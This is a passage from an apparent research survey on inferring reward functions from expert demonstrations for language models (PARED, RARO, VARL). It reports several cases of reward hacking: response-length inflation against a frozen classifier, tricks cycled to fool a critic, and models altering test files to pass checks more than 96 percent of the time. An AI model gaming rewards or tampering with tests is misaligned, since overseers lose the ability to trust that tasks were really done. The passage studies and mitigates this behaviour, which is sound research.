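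SFT on the demonstrations gave a win rate of 79.0 percent against the original model, and further training with PARED raised this to 85.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 75.7 to 81.9 and 83.0 to 88.2, do not overlap, but they account only for the limited number of test prompts, not for variation between training runs. These figures exclude inconsistent judgements. If each of those counts as half a win, the win rate still rises, from 73.9 percent with SFT to 81.3 percent after PARED.

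Wiliński and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. For another comparison, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward and trains the model to prefer the expert's response to one of its own. They repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its original version.

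| Training | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| PARED only | 72.1 | 51.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then the hand-written reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

The comparison with the hand-written reward directly tests the weak claim, that demonstrations reduce the error in a specification. The results are mixed, as the inferred reward did 12 points better with Qwen2.5 but 14 points worse with Gemma 3. Both rewards depend on the same written instructions for scoring helpfulness and harmlessness, so the demonstrations only determined how to combine those scores with topic and length.

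It is also unclear why the model improved after SFT. Closer resemblance to the expert does not seem to explain it, because a standard measure of the distance between the model's features and the expert's rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during PARED training, although some individual features moved closer. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have preferred qualities, such as longer responses, that the reward encouraged for other reasons.

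### A reward for length

The clearest failure came when Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once, froze it, and trained the SFT model on the resulting reward. The model's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. Its win rate against the original model fell from 79.0 percent after SFT alone to 58.1 percent.

Training was very successful by the frozen classifier's scores, though. When one expert response and one model response were picked at random, the classifier rated the model's as more expert-like about 92 percent of the time.

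The weights explain most of this. With length measured as a fraction of 2,048 tokens, the adult classifier had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. Growing from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the sum of these two terms by about 2.4, which multiplies the odds of an "expert" label by more than 10. The products of length with other features alter this figure, but the two main terms keep increasing with length. The classifier had learned a pattern from responses of ordinary length, and the model exploited it far outside that range, much as agents exploited frozen rewards in Atari games.

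Refitting the classifier suppressed the problem. Average length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the classifier could barely distinguish the two sources. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the model with the refitted reward 84.2 percent of the time.

Removing length from the features worked about as well, with a win rate of 83.7 percent using the frozen classifier and 84.6 percent using the refitted one. It also seemed to help PARED without SFT, which reached 84.6 percent instead of 72.1, though these two figures come from separate rounds of judging. The designer's choice of features therefore made at least as much difference as the extra training after SFT.

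Named features made the fault easier to find than it would be in a neural network that scores raw text. But refitting has a drawback for anyone who wants to replace a written objective, because, like GAIL, it produces a trained model and no lasting reward function.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach and propose learning the reward from expert data separately from any policy, so that people can inspect it, correct it and reuse it for other models. They object that current methods tie the reward to one model's training, so the effort of learning it is wasted when developers replace the model. A fixed reward is risky, as PARED's frozen classifier shows, because it has to be right about responses that no expert wrote. To address this, Malomgré and Simoens propose continual auditing, in which automated testers search for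 faults in the reward and human experts approve the repairs. This might work, but it relies on people recognising a bad reward.

A fixed reward is safer when the optimisation is weak. Inverse-RLignment (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) also uses a fixed classifier, which, according to Wiliński and colleagues, learns to tell a model's responses after SFT from its responses before SFT. Since one model wrote both sets, the classifier has less opportunity to rely on differences between authors. Sun and van der Schaar used the classifier only to choose the best of several responses, and left repeated retraining to future work. Choosing among a model's existing responses leaves much less room for exploitation than training the model on the score. PARED's classifier gave only a modest benefit when used this way, with its choice from 16 responses beating a random one 58.2 percent of the time.

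### A critic that reasons

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the simple classifier with a language model critic that reasons before it decides. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), shows the critic an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question. The critic picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Reinforcement learning trains the same language model both to answer questions and to act as the critic.

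In the mathematics experiments, the critic earned 1 point for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so choosing an answer was better than declaring a tie only when the critic had more than a 55 percent chance of being right. The model that wrote the other answer earned 1 point if the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Without the option of a tie, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, and the reward would be mostly noise.

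The table compares RARO with SFT and with reinforcement learning that uses an automatic check. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a set of math problems. The poetry figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published one on the same theme.

| Training | Countdown, % correct (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath, % correct (7 billion) | Poetry, % of wins (7 billion) |
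|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Automatic check | 57.7 | 66.2 | not available |

These are large gains over SFT, and in Countdown RARO came close to training with an automatic check. But the demonstrations in the two mathematical tasks were unusually informative. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and Cai and colleagues discarded any problem it could not solve. For DeepMath, they used only the correct final answers. The critic's job was therefore close to marking against an answer key. Poetry is a better test of learning an unstated objective, and the model still lost three times out of four on that task.

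The model also learned to exploit the critic. It cycled through tricks, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. Cai and colleagues addressed this by drawing half of the critic's training examples from a store of all the model's past answers. Without the store, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent.

RARO's reward is harder to inspect than PARED's. The critic can write out its reasons, but Cai and colleagues could not reduce them to a stable set of standards. They also found that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training. In the poetry task, the rewards rose and fell throughout training. If the critic had learned what poets were trying to achieve, its standards should have become stable.

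### Demonstrations combined with automatic checks

Automatic checks have the reverse weakness, since they can test whether an answer is correct but usually miss how it achieves this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). Its reward is

R = C × D

where C is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. A response must pass the check to earn anything, and among those that pass, the ones that resemble the demonstrations earn more.

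One experiment used 22,000 human corrections to faulty programs. Training on the tests alone taught the model to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to. VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50 to 65 percent while keeping the changes about as small as those people made. In another experiment, models wrote stories, and C depended on whether a language model preferred the story to a human one. After training on C alone, more than half of the models' stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent, slightly less than training on C alone did, but its stories were much closer in style to the human ones.

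The experiment most relevant to outer alignment used a faulty check. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test for that solution, so it could pass by altering the test. Models trained with SFT and then on the check alone cheated more than 96 percent of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With VARL, the model cheated in about 1 percent of responses, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20 to 60 percent.

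In this task, multiplying the two scores worked markedly better than adding them. Suppose a response cheats to get a C of 1, and the classifier gives it a D of 0.02. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0.02, while adding them would give 1.02, more than any honest attempt that failed would get.

The demonstrations came from another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and 10 percent of them cheated too. A model that imitated them exactly would have cheated about as often, so the low rate must have some other cause. During training, cheating briefly became common and then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that once the model cheated often, the classifier began to treat cheating as a sign that the model had produced the output.

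This is encouraging because honest solutions do not directly show what to do about a loophole. The classifier could still penalise cheating because its input included the altered test file. It would have no such evidence against a trick that left both files looking normal. Damani and colleagues do not claim that VARL will always prevent reward hacking.

VARL is good evidence for the weak claim because demonstrations repaired a faulty written reward. However, they could not replace that reward in these experiments. When Damani and colleagues removed the check and trained on D alone, the model learned to make small edits to programs but did not become better at fixing them. In the puzzle task, it rarely cheated but improved little at solving puzzles.

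### Recovering the reward of a trained model

IRL can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator, as in *Insights from the Inverse*, a 2024 paper by Joselowitz and colleagues. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the paper applied a form of IRL to models trained with RLHF, looking for the reward that favoured the observed behaviour by the widest margin. A neural network computed this reward from the language model's internal activity. The paper then used the recovered rewards to fine-tune models.

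Experiments that recover a reward from a language model's behaviour can come close to measuring the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward a system trained on and the one its behaviour seems to optimise. Unlike researchers studying people, a model's developers know which reward they used, so they can compare the recovered reward with it and treat a large difference as a warning.

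Close agreement on the tested prompts would be weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, because many reward functions can fit the same responses. The agent trained in mazes with red doors would have passed such a test in any maze of the same kind.

### Intentions or the look of expert text

A classifier can use any difference to separate the expert's responses from the model's, even one the expert doesn't care about. If every expert writes "colour" and the model writes "color", the classifier can separate them by spelling, and its score will reward British spelling. Once the model adopts that spelling, the refitted classifier has to use another difference. The process can stop when the classifier finds no more differences, so the result depends on which differences it can detect.

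Wiliński and colleagues' classifier gave GPT-5.1's demonstrations a higher score than a smaller model's responses in 87.5 percent of random pairs. The figure fell to 67.6 percent (chance is 50 percent) when they compared the demonstrations with responses that GPT-5.1 wrote without the special instructions for adults or children. Much of what the classifier detected was therefore a difference between the two models rather than the instructed behaviour. Some of this may be a real difference in quality, since GPT-5.1 is the stronger model.

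GPT-5.1 behaved differently for children because it was prompted to give them stricter, age-appropriate answers. The demonstrations therefore reflected a written specification, which makes it harder to claim that PARED learned an objective nobody had written down. They also contain no direct evidence about what any parent or child wants.

Length also caused problems outside PARED. When Damani and colleagues gave their classifier the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated widely during training. Training became more stable when they gave the classifier only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. As with PARED, people had to decide which aspects of the demonstrations mattered.

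RARO provides the best evidence that a critic can learn more than what expert answers look like. Cai and colleagues used the trained critic to run a knockout tournament among 16 of the model's own answers. The tournament included no expert answers, so the critic could not succeed by recognising one. On DeepMath, choosing the winner raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 58 to 68 percent, so the critic must have learned something about which answers are correct. In poetry, the same procedure left the model's win rate unchanged at 25 percent. The critic seems to have learned the intended standard where a language model can work out the right answer, but there is little sign that it did so for matters of taste.

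Language models, not people, judged the results for PARED, RARO's poems and VARL's stories. These judges may share preferences with the models that wrote the demonstrations or scored the features. In a stronger test, people would compare responses, including some that keep an expert's style but contain a serious error. A reward that captured the expert's intention should give those responses low scores.

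The models trained in this research were fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Computing time is not an obvious barrier to using larger ones, since each step of RARO took only 15 to 32 percent longer than a step of training with an automatic check, although RARO needed more steps. Companies are interested in these methods. Wulfmeier and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, and Cai and colleagues at Together AI, which offers a service for fine-tuning models. But published experiments do not show that a company uses a method in its products. In the standard process that Zeng and colleagues describe, demonstrations are still used for SFT and the reward comes from preference comparisons. It is unclear whether any developer has trained a released model on a reward inferred from demonstrations.
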